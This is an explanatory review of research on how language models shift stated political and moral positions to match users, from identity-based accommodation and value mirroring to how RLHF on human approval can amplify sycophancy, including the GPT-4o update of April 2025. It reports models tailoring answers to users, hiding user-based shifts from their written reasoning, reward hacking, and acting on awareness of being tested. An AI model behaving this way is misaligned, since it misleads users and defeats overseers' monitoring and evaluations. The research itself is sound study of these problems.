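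This is a hypothesis, and the informal tests cannot establish it. They included few conversations and no base models or intermediate checkpoints. They also compared steering in small models with ordinary cues in much larger ones, so size or method could explain the contrast. The salary result has a simpler explanation, since the right salary depends mainly on the job, and even an adviser who knew both incomes might recommend the same figure. Because the question about income came last, the model may not have inferred income until it was asked. In the book test, the emoji could have suggested a light mood without suggesting that the user was a woman.

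Evidence from a related mechanism supports only part of the hypothesis. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measured how strongly certain attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, drew Llama 3.1 8B toward a wrong answer asserted in the prompt. The ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.116 after instruction tuning, compared with 0.051 in the base model. The mechanism existed before post-training, as the hypothesis would suggest, but in this case tuning strengthened it. The study also tested an answer stated in the prompt, which is a very different cue from an income that the user never mentions.

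A better test would be to ask every checkpoint of an open model both questions. If the hypothesis is right, the gap in estimated income should persist across training stages while the gap in advice shrinks.

### Users whom the model recognizes

Sometimes a model has information about a specific person, not just a group. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, includes the user's account email address in the text the model reads. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study with Transluce, an AI research organisation, on what they call user awareness, the capacity to infer who the user is and use that information.

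The researchers created 280 user identities in four groups of 70: prominent people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary invented Americans. Each identity had an email address and a short note giving the person's name and background. Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Sonnet 5 then received the same tasks for every identity. It chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and stated how confident it was that it would really act that way. It also estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded replies written by an assistant, and responded to requests that might be harmful.

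The average shifts were small. With prominent AI people, Claude's confidence in its own actions was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary users, and its estimated chance of solving a problem was 1.5 points lower. Its grades fell by 0.11 points out of 10. Invented employees of the same organisations produced smaller shifts in the same direction. Confidence barely changed for celebrities outside AI, so fame alone does not explain the result.

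A few identities had much larger effects. For Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, confidence fell by 5.0 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. For Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of the AI industry, suspicion rose by 14 points. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but 8 of the 10 with the largest overall effects. These results measure a model's reaction to a name and are not evidence about the people themselves.

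Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with four invented users on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered stated confidence on 22 of the models, significantly on 16. They also repeated the full set of identities on the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Safety researchers again took 8 of the top 10 places, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had the largest effect and Askell ranked 45th.

The models seldom mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, doing so in only 0.84% of trials in the main runs with Claude. The drop in confidence remained when the researchers switched reasoning off, so explicit reasoning about the user cannot be its only cause. Older models mentioned the user more often. In the comparison across models, Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of its reasoning, while the newest Claude and GPT models did so less than 3% of the time. Someone who monitors only the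 reasoning would therefore miss most of these shifts.

The study measured confidence, grading and suspicion more than moral or political stance. Even in the ethical dilemmas, the main result is how sure Claude was of its choice rather than which option it chose. The researchers also selected tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot. Several other tasks, including judging whether a transcript showed cheating, had shown none. The size of the shifts is therefore a poor guide to how much recognizing a user would change the model's answer to a political question, such as one about rent caps.

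The main problem with tests that use invented users, such as the tenant and the landlord, is that they leave out public figures. A model could treat every invented landlord alike and still respond differently to a property magnate whose name and opinions appeared often in its training text. The results are more reassuring for tests meant to represent ordinary people. After a correction for random variation, the standard deviation of Claude's confidence was only 0.44 percentage points across ordinary identities, compared with 1.54 across prominent AI people. To cover public figures too, researchers would have to include real names, along with invented people with the same employer or job, to separate recognition of the person from a reaction to the role.

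## How far a model's stated positions move with the user

In three 2026 studies of released chat models, every model that gave enough usable answers shifted its answers toward the views suggested by the user's stated politics. The size of the shift varied widely between models.

### A conservative asks the question

In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel put 1,643 questions to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from the Political Compass Test, a Pew quiz that sorts Americans into political types, and Pew's national opinion surveys. When the prompt didn't describe the user, all six models leaned left on all three sets of questions. The researchers then repeated 587 of the questions under six conditions that differed only in an opening sentence about the asker, for a total of 30,990 responses.

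For the survey questions, they compared each answer with those of real Democrats and Republicans. Their measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the least total movement along the answer scale that would turn one spread of answers into the other. This is how often the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on the 500 most divisive survey questions:

| Who is asking | Answers closer to Democrats' (range across the six models) |
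|---|---|
| No description | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative introduction lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 ended lowest, at 14% to 15%. On the Political Compass Test, scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right), GPT-5 moved from −1.07 to +0.47. Only GPT-4o stayed left of centre, moving from −1.12 to −0.50. Weaker cues, in which the asker claimed to work for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, or for the progressive Center for American Progress, had weaker effects in the same direction.

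The models' stated positions moved an average distance of 0.081 toward Republicans for the conservative user and 0.010 toward Democrats for the progressive user, a ratio of about eight to one. The asymmetry appeared in every model, in three more runs of the main conditions, and in another run in which the models always chose their most probable next word.

### How much room was left to move

The models had much less room to move left than right, because only 23% to 30% of their answers were closer to Republicans' without a cue. The progressive cue lowered that share by 10 to 17 points, between a third and three quarters of the possible drop. The conservative cue raised it by 28 to 62 points, between a third and nine tenths of the possible rise of 70 to 77 points. These proportions overlap heavily. Converted to log-odds at the midpoint of each range, the shifts are about 1.1 for the progressive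 cue and 1.9 for the conservative cue, which is less than twice as large.

The eightfold figure depends on distances, which also have a limitation. Each model gave one answer per question, but Democrats disagree among themselves. If 70% of Democrats choose the first of two options, a model that chooses it is still 0.30 away from them and cannot get any closer. On a scale with more options, a model that moves from a moderate to an extreme left-wing answer may end up further from Democrats as a group, while still being closer to them than to Republicans. This could explain why the progressive cue raised the share of Democratic-leaning answers but barely changed the distance.

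The ratio is also unstable because it divides by a number close to zero. When Törnberg and Schimmel measured both shifts by distance from Democrats, the conservative effect was about 13 times as large as the progressive one. When they averaged four runs, the progressive effect rounded to zero, so the ratio had no useful value. The conservative result does not depend on the ratio. One sentence made six left-leaning models agree with Republicans more often than with Democrats, which a ceiling on the left cannot explain.

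Törnberg and Schimmel accept that a ceiling effect is a natural explanation for the asymmetry, but they also see evidence of accommodation in the differences between models. Models that leaned further left without a cue moved further right for the conservative user (a correlation of 0.80) and less far left for the progressive one (−0.79). They argue that a fixed ideology would produce the opposite pattern, since a strongly left-leaning model should move less in response to a conservative cue.

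The trouble is that the baseline appears on both sides of this correlation. Let B be a model's leftward lean without a cue and A its lean after the conservative introduction, so that the shift is B − A. If A and B are unrelated across models, the correlation between B and B − A is

s_B / √(s_B² + s_A²),

where s_B and s_A are the standard deviations of B and A. If the two are equally spread out, this comes to 0.71, although no model's baseline had any influence on where it ended up. The expected value is smaller if A varies more than B, as it did for the shares in the table, so this may not account for the whole correlation. But with only six models, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.98. The correlation is therefore weak evidence for accommodation.

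### The asker whom models imagine

Even with no description of the asker, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time as the one the asker wanted. In a separate test, they identified the likely asker as a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst in 94% of 353 descriptions, mostly because of the multiple-choice format. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that audits of political bias partly measure how a model adapts to the auditor it imagines.

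Their other results suggest that this adaptation accounts for only a small part of the left lean. The models placed the imagined asker at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle. If the models leaned left mainly to suit an imagined progressive, introducing the asker as an ordinary American answering a survey should remove much of the lean. On the 30 most divisive questions, this introduction moved answers away from Democrats by only 0.035, compared with 0.469 when the asker was introduced as a conservative. Introducing the asker as a retiree had nearly the same small effect, and introducing them as a student doing homework had almost none.

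The 75% figure may also have a simpler explanation. The prompt asked for the answer the asker wanted and the model's own answer together, so a model could name the answer it was about to give as the wanted one. Törnberg and Schimmel do not claim that the lean would disappear under a neutral prompt, and they doubt that anyone could write a clearly neutral one.

### An identity, an opinion, or both

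A user who says they are conservative gives a model a strong hint about what to say on most political questions. Fu and colleagues separated the effect of belonging to a political group from the effect of holding an opinion. They wrote 450 policy dilemmas on the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, each with a short news item containing evidence for both sides. In one item, a higher minimum wage raised low-paid workers' hourly earnings by 20%, but 12% of small businesses moved to neighbouring areas.

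Thirteen models then wrote an opinion on each item in up to 200 words. The prompts gave the user's identity, the user's opinion, both, or neither. Three judge models scored every reply from −10 to +10.

All 13 models moved toward the politics of the described group. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 moved the most, by up to 9 points to the right and 7 to the left. Most models also moved toward a stated opinion, but they tended to be different models. The table gives the directional susceptibility of three of them:

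| Model | Identity only | Opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Across all 13 models, the Spearman correlation between the two columns was −0.76, where −1 would mean that the models' ranking in one column is the exact reverse of their ranking in the other. The approximate 95% confidence interval is −0.92 to −0.36, so the negative correlation is unlikely to be due to chance if the models are a fair sample.

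The reason for the reversal is less clear. The identity was in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer normally writes, while the opinion was in the user's message. A model that gives the system prompt more weight would look susceptible to identity and resistant to opinion, even if it treated the two kinds of information alike. Fu and colleagues checked this by swapping the placement of the two cues for 30 items. Identity still affected Qwen3 32B, and opinion still affected Llama 3.3 70B. But they tested only one model with each cue, and the check doesn't show whether the effects stayed the same size, so placement could still explain part of the negative correlation.

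The prompt may also have encouraged the models to tailor their replies. It described the task as providing an analysis for a user with a given background, and listed the profile under the heading "user context". A human analyst given the same brief could reasonably assume that they should take the client's politics into account. The profiles also include some views that the models would otherwise have had to guess. For example, the profile for Faith and Flag Conservatives mentions that 75% prefer military strength to diplomacy, and some of the dilemmas concern military spending. The identity results therefore reflect both deference to the user and compliance with an apparent request, and they are weak evidence of how models respond to a user who mentions a political group in passing.

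### When the two cues meet

Giving a model cues about both the user's identity and opinion moved its positions less than the sum of the separate shifts. The combined shift averaged between 3.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the model, while the separate shifts added up to between 6.6 and 10.5 points. Some of the gap comes from users whose opinions conflicted with their group's. But even when identity and opinion agreed, the combined shift was only 5.4 to 6.4 points.

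One explanation is that the two cues carry much of the same information. If a model has already been told that a user opposes regulation, telling it that she is a conservative adds little. The measure could also exaggerate the effect. It averages the absolute sizes of the shifts, so ordinary variation between replies inflates the figure for each cue, and adding the two figures counts that variation twice.

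The opinions also differed across the conditions. For users with an identity, Fu and colleagues wrote new stories in the voice of the group, and at least one fails to argue its intended side. It is meant to make the right-leaning case on family leave in the voice of the Outsider Left, but it ends with a call for paid leave as a right. This makes the results hard to interpret when identity and opinion conflict. When Committed Conservatives expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B moved nearly 7 points to the right. Identity may have outweighed the opinion, or the stories may have drifted toward what the group would normally say. The judges also agreed less in this condition, so Fu and colleagues advise caution about its exact figures.

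### Why a tailored reply can look balanced

When the only information about a user was their identity, replies often looked balanced even though their position had moved. The judges marked replies that ignored trade-offs and treated one position as the only defensible one. They marked 18% of replies when there was no information about the user, 30% when there was an identity, 38% when there was an opinion and 49% when there were both.

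The model can repeat the one-sided argument in an opinion story, but an identity supplies no argument, so the position may instead shift through emphasis and tone while both sides still appear. The instructions also barred the models from mentioning the user's name, persona or social category, which removed the most obvious sign of tailoring. A landlord who reads a single reply about rent caps cannot tell that a tenant would have received a different one.

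Replies appeared balanced on average, but some models were openly one-sided. On energy questions, the judges found that Gemma 4 31B left out one side's facts in 60% of its replies when it was given the user's identity, compared with 19% when it had no information about the user. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 12% and 11%.

### Moving away from the user

Kimi K2.5 moves away from the opinions users state, which is divergence if judged by behaviour alone. In accommodation theory, speakers diverge mainly to mark a group identity or to keep their distance from the listener. Kimi's other results don't fit that explanation. It adopts conservative positions as soon as users introduce themselves as conservatives, which a speaker who wanted distance from conservatives would be unlikely to do.

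The model may instead have been supplying the side of the argument the user left out. The judges scored only the reply, so a reply full of counterarguments would count as leaning against the user even if the whole exchange was balanced. Presenting the same story as someone else's newspaper column could test this. If Kimi still leaned against the column, it would be responding to a one-sided text rather than distancing itself from the person asking.

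In another anomaly, six of the 13 models moved 1.2 to 4.0 points less far right for Faith and Flag Conservatives, the most conservative group in Fu and colleagues' ranking, than for Committed Conservatives. MiMo V2 Flash moved only about 1 point to the right for Faith and Flag Conservatives. Reading the replies, Fu and colleagues noticed that the affected models became more detached and wrote about the group instead of adopting its point of view.

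This is weaker convergence, not divergence, because the models still moved toward the user. The smaller shift could reflect training that makes models cautious around labels they associate with extremism. A more ordinary possibility is that the models were less able to infer the user's views, because the profile stresses religion, abortion and same-sex marriage, which reveal little about what someone thinks of air-quality rules or the cost of cloud services.

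### Loaded words, assumptions and biographies

Most users do not state their politics, but their wording may reveal them. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used a dataset they call POLI-SHIFT to test ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They compared prompts with opposing terms for the same thing, opposing assumptions built into a question, and different biographies of the user. They use the term "ideological mimicry" when a model shifts toward the political position that any of these cues signals.

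On a five-point scale, changing only the terms moved the average answer by 0.74 points, and changing the assumptions moved it by 1.14. In the seven open-weight models, changing the terms reversed the model's position in 16.9% of pairs, compared with 4.2% in the three closed models. The closed models differed widely in multiple choice, where GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in no more than 0.9%.

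The results for assumptions are weaker evidence that models adapt to the user. In multiple choice, the models rated separate statements for and against a position, and the researchers reversed the scores for the statements against it. A model that agreed with every statement would therefore show a large effect without responding to anyone's politics. In free text, where assumptions had their largest effects for eight of the ten models, an answer may just accept a claim in the question. If a question emphasizes pressure on public services, a reply that discusses this pressure has responded to new content in the question.

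The biographies come closest to the definition of a value shift, because the question stayed the same. Stated ideology moved every model with enough usable answers toward the user's side. These are the gaps between its average answers to liberal and conservative users:

| Model | Gap on the five-point scale |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.61 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.68 |
| Command A | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.47 |
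| Qwen 3.6 27B | 1.48 |

The largest possible gap is 4 points, so Claude's is about 15% of the maximum and Qwen's about 37%. These are averages over many questions, and the changes on a few of them could be much larger. Claude declined 17.9% of the biography prompts at the first attempt. The effect of ideology remained when the researchers compared only questions that a model had answered for users of different ideologies.

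These experiments give little support to a general rule that models move further right than left. Across terms and assumptions, loaded wording shifted answers from the ordinary survey questions by 0.74 points when it favoured the side that liberal biographies moved the models toward, but by only 0.23 when it favoured the other side. Törnberg and Schimmel found the reverse asymmetry, though the comparison isn't exact because they kept each question the same, whereas the loaded questions differed in content from the survey questions. Still, the direction in which a model moves furthest seems to depend on the cue and the baseline as well as the model.

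### How often Claude repeats a user's values

Experiments with invented users can isolate a cue, but they can't show how often people's values come up in ordinary use. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, examined this using 308,210 real conversations from a week in February 2025. The researchers kept conversations in which Claude's replies required interpretation as well as facts, and used Claude to label both the users' values and Claude's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced about nine tenths of the conversations in the original sample, so the results describe a much older model than the ones tested in the POLI-SHIFT experiments.

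| Claude's response to the user's values | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% |
| Mild support | 14.5% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% |
| Reframing | 6.6% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% |
| No values to respond to | 35.7% |

When users expressed values, Claude supported those values about two thirds of the time and resisted them about one time in twelve. Strong support was especially common for values such as community building. Strong resistance mostly occurred when users tried to obtain harmful or unethical content, and reframing mostly occurred when they discussed mental health or relationships.

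Huang and colleagues also measured mirroring, where the user and Claude express the same value, such as authenticity. Among exchanges where the user displayed a value, mirroring occurred in 20.1% of those where Claude was supportive, 15.3% of those where it reframed the user's values, and 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted them. The last figure is low partly by definition, since a reply that opposes a value will rarely promote it.

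Claude can mirror a user's values without changing its own. The study did not compare Claude's responses to the same request from users with different values, so it cannot show what Claude would have said if the user's values had been different. Claude expressed clarity in 16.6% of all conversations, so it would sometimes match a user who valued clarity by chance. The labelling instructions also counted helping users achieve what they value as an expression of that value. Users who valued authenticity were most often writing marketing content, fiction or career materials, and helping someone write an authentic-sounding job application does not require Claude to change its position on anything. Anthropic acknowledges in its blog post *Values in the wild* that some mirroring is appropriate and some is sycophancy, and that the results do not distinguish between them.

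### Current models and their training

Developers' political tests often don't measure how far a model's stated positions move with the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines even-handedness as treating opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. A model could meet this standard by writing equally good essays for and against a rent cap and still recommend the cap to tenants but not to landlords.

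The gaps for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna were measured directly on recent models, but they do not necessarily apply to more capable ones such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Newer models may also respond to the test itself. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), reports that internal evidence linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying system with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). These audits did not measure political adaptation, but they raise the possibility that a model will respond differently to an invented landlord than to a real one because it recognizes the test.

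Tests of finished models also cannot show which training stage caused a shift. Suppose a chat model's answers to liberals and conservatives differ by 0.7 points. If its base version showed no gap, post-training created one, but if the base version showed a gap of 2 points, post-training removed most of it. Comparing different companies' models doesn't identify the stage either, because they differ in pretraining text and size as well as post-training. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that RLHF plausibly reinforces the behaviour, but did not test this. Identifying the stage requires comparing checkpoints, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues note.

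## Whether training on human approval teaches agreement

Preference optimization is the usual suspect when a model agrees too readily, because it rewards replies that people like. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces the problem from raters to the reward model and then to the chat model. To explain why a model would also change its position for a landlord who has given no opinion, the argument needs a further step:

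1. Raters tend to prefer replies that match their own views.
2. A reward model trained on their choices learns to score agreement highly.
3. Optimizing a chat model against that reward makes it agree more often.
4. What the model learns from users who state their opinions carries over to users whose opinions it has to guess.

This is the counterpart of the approval motive in people. Any of the steps could fail while the others hold.

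### What raters reward

In 2023, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted

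P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

where φ is 1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither does, and α is the weight that raters seem to give that feature. The model predicted 71.3% of the choices it had not seen, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also rewarded truthfulness. With everything else equal, no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

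Later work found a similar tilt, but not everywhere. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far replies validated users' claims in three datasets. The grader matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 test items. The table shows how often the preferred reply was the more validating one, minus how often it was the less validating one, in percentage points:

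| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that raters enjoy flattery, since much of their preference for agreement involves claims that deserve it. The row on contested moral claims, where neither side is plainly wrong, is the most relevant to value shifts, however. Two of the three datasets reward agreement on these claims quite strongly, while Community Alignment, whose annotators were recruited in five countries to capture diverse values, hardly does.

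These figures compare replies with the user's claim, not with the rater's own view. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that a rater might favour an agreeing reply because it seems supportive or because the rater shares the belief. They conjecture that, if shared beliefs matter, the preference for agreement should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the replies, but they do not test this. The large margins in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on replies, are consistent with the conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their models, prompts and instructions.

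The distinction matters because a preference for one's own views does not necessarily reward agreement with the user. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans to rate replies on 20 divisive issues, including abortion and gun control. The participants had not written the prompts. These are their average approval scores, from 0 to 1, for three kinds of reply written by GPT 5.4:

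| Reply | Raters on the conservative side | Raters on the liberal side | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Gives a paragraph to each side | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.685 |

People clearly preferred replies that took their side. But if a developer pooled ratings from equal numbers on each side, the balanced reply would receive the highest overall rating. The raters' partisanship would teach a model to agree with its user only if the prompt revealed the rater's side, as it might if the rater had written it. On average, the balanced reply lost less than 10% of each side's approval, although conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion.

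A more basic objection is that raters may have no stable preferences to learn. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that their answers often express no real preference, especially on complex questions about values. In a small retest for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same reply 68% of the time. Random inconsistency would shrink a tilt toward agreement but not create one, so the objection counts more against the strength of the effect than against its existence. Experiments reviewed in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found that users rated sycophantic replies higher in quality and had more trust in the models that wrote them.

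### From raters to a reward model

If raters choose an agreeing reply over a correcting one with probability P, the reward model's logistic formula fits their choices best when the agreeing reply's reward minus the correcting reply's reward equals the log-odds of P. This gap is 0.5 when raters choose the agreeing reply 62% of the time and 0.24 when they choose it 56% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues show that a reward model can score agreeing replies lower on average even when raters prefer them in most comparisons. A strong dislike of a few fawning replies can outweigh a mild preference for the rest. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing replies each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing replies then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 = −0.095, so the reward model scores them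 slightly lower than the correction on average.

Reward models sometimes score agreement with a mistaken user above a correction. Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also chose the correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to someone else's mistaken belief, and the sycophantic replies were the best of 4,096 attempts, so some raters may simply have been persuaded.

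The problem persists in newer models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took questions that five open reward models could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

It is harder to show that the reward models learned this from raters, because a reward model is built from a language model that may already tend to follow a user's suggestion. Three of the five models came from the same training pipeline but started from different language models, and their error rates were 24%, 31% and 43%. The starting model seems to matter as well as the comparison data. These tests also used questions with correct answers, so they don't measure how strongly a reward model favours a user's side on rent caps.

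### Why optimization can amplify a small preference

Shapira and colleagues explain how a modest preference in the reward can become a large change in behaviour. For a given prompt, RLHF looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where the sums run over all possible replies. The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler penalty. The starting version, π_ref, has usually been through SFT, so it is not a base model. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty weight. Here it is the weight itself, so a smaller β means stronger optimization.)

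To find the maximum, define a new set of probabilities,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes them add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

Putting this into the original expression cancels π_ref and leaves

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π*(y)].

Only the second term depends on π. Its sum is another Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when π and π* are the same. The best policy is therefore π*, the starting version with each reply's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. DPO rearranges the same solution, so in the ideal case it also produces π*.

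Now divide the replies into those that agree with the user and those that do not. Let p be the starting probability of agreement, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average values of exp(r/β) in the agreeing and non-agreeing groups. Then

new odds of agreement = [p / (1 − p)] × (m₁ / m₀),

and the change in probability is

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

The numerator is the covariance between agreement and exp(r/β) under the starting version. Agreement rises if replies that agree have a higher average exp(r/β) than replies that don't, and falls if they have a lower one. When optimization is weak, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so comparing the two groups' average rewards is enough to predict the direction of the change.

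Suppose a model agrees 40% of the time before training, every agreeing reply earns 0.5 more than every other reply, and β is 0.5. The starting odds of agreement are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Training multiplies them by exp(0.5/0.5), or 2.72, which gives odds of 1.81 and a probability of about 64%. Agreement would reach 52% with β = 1 and 83% with β = 0.25. At β = 0.5, a model that initially agreed 2% of the time would rise to only about 5%, because it rarely produces the replies that training would reinforce.

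The reward gap in this example corresponds to raters choosing agreement 62% of the time. The largest effect in Sharma and colleagues' regression corresponds to a rate of about 56%, which would raise agreement from 40% to 52% at the same β.

Stronger optimization can also turn an increase in agreement into a decrease. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while a correction scores 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Corrections have a lower average score, so at β = 5 agreement rises slightly, from 40% to 41%. At β = 0.5, optimization is strong enough to favor the rare corrections that score 5, and agreement falls below 1%.

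Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with open reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then sampled several replies from another model and kept the one with the highest reward. With more samples, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. But they used different instructions to generate the agreeing and correcting replies, so some of the reward gap may reflect an encouraging tone instead of agreement itself.

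On most prompts, the reward favoured correction. Optimization amplifies agreement where the reward favours it, but this does not imply that RLHF makes models more agreeable overall. The results for Claude 2 were also mixed. During reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise texts the user liked and to repeat users' mistakes. Yet when Sharma and colleagues used the same preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier model, the chosen replies repeated fewer mistakes and agreed with wrong answers less often. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training stages must have contributed. Yao and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement between studies to measurement, because counting changed answers does not separate the influence of a user's claim from how firmly the model held its original answer.

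### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever a reply endorses a user's false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = β log(m₁ / m₀),

or zero if this is negative. In the example, λ is 0.5 × log(2.72), or 0.5, which removes the reward gap and returns agreement to 40%. Of all the policies that agree no more than the starting version, this one stays closest to the policy that ordinary RLHF would have produced, so it gives up as little as possible of what RLHF taught.

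The correction has several costs:

- Training needs a detector that can recognize agreement, including agreement through selective framing. The chat model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.
- A separate penalty for every prompt is too expensive at scale. A single average penalty will be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others.
- The penalty does nothing about agreement that was there before RLHF, so a model that starts at 40% stays there.

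Nobody has yet tested the exact correction in a full training run, though earlier work reduced sycophancy by using a similar penalty to select among sampled replies. Fein and colleagues instead removed a single direction associated with user agreement from the reward models' activations. They could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

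The penalty is also hard to apply to political and moral questions. It applies when the user's belief is false, but support for a rent cap is neither true nor false in that sense. A developer would need a different rule, such as penalizing a position only when it changes depending on the user.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT showed how quickly reward signals can alter behaviour at scale. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April to limit the effects, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

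OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the update had introduced a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

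OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks and gave more weight to the positive results. Approval had influenced both the training and the decision to release the model, so that decision could not be relied on to catch a fault in the training.

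The episode supports the claim that rewarding approval can increase sycophancy, but it was not a controlled experiment. Several things changed at once, and OpenAI says only that they likely contributed. Its account also concerns flattery and emotional validation, and includes no measurement of political or moral positions. The episode does show that reinforcement learning can reduce sycophancy as well as increase it, since OpenAI says another reward signal had been restraining it.

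### From stated opinions to guessed ones

Even if approval teaches models to agree with stated opinions, it may not teach them to favour rent caps for tenants and oppose them for landlords. This is the weakest part of the argument. In ordinary comparison data, raters see a prompt and some replies but no profile of the user, so the reward cannot depend on who the user is unless the prompt reveals it. Even when the prompt reveals that the user is a landlord, the rater doesn't see what the model would have told a tenant, and so cannot notice the inconsistency.

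Sharma and colleagues' regression of rater preferences originally had separate features for matching the beliefs users state and the beliefs they only imply. The two effects could not be reliably separated, so the published estimate combines them. We therefore cannot conclude from it that raters reward a reply for matching an implied view, let alone a view guessed from someone's job or politics.

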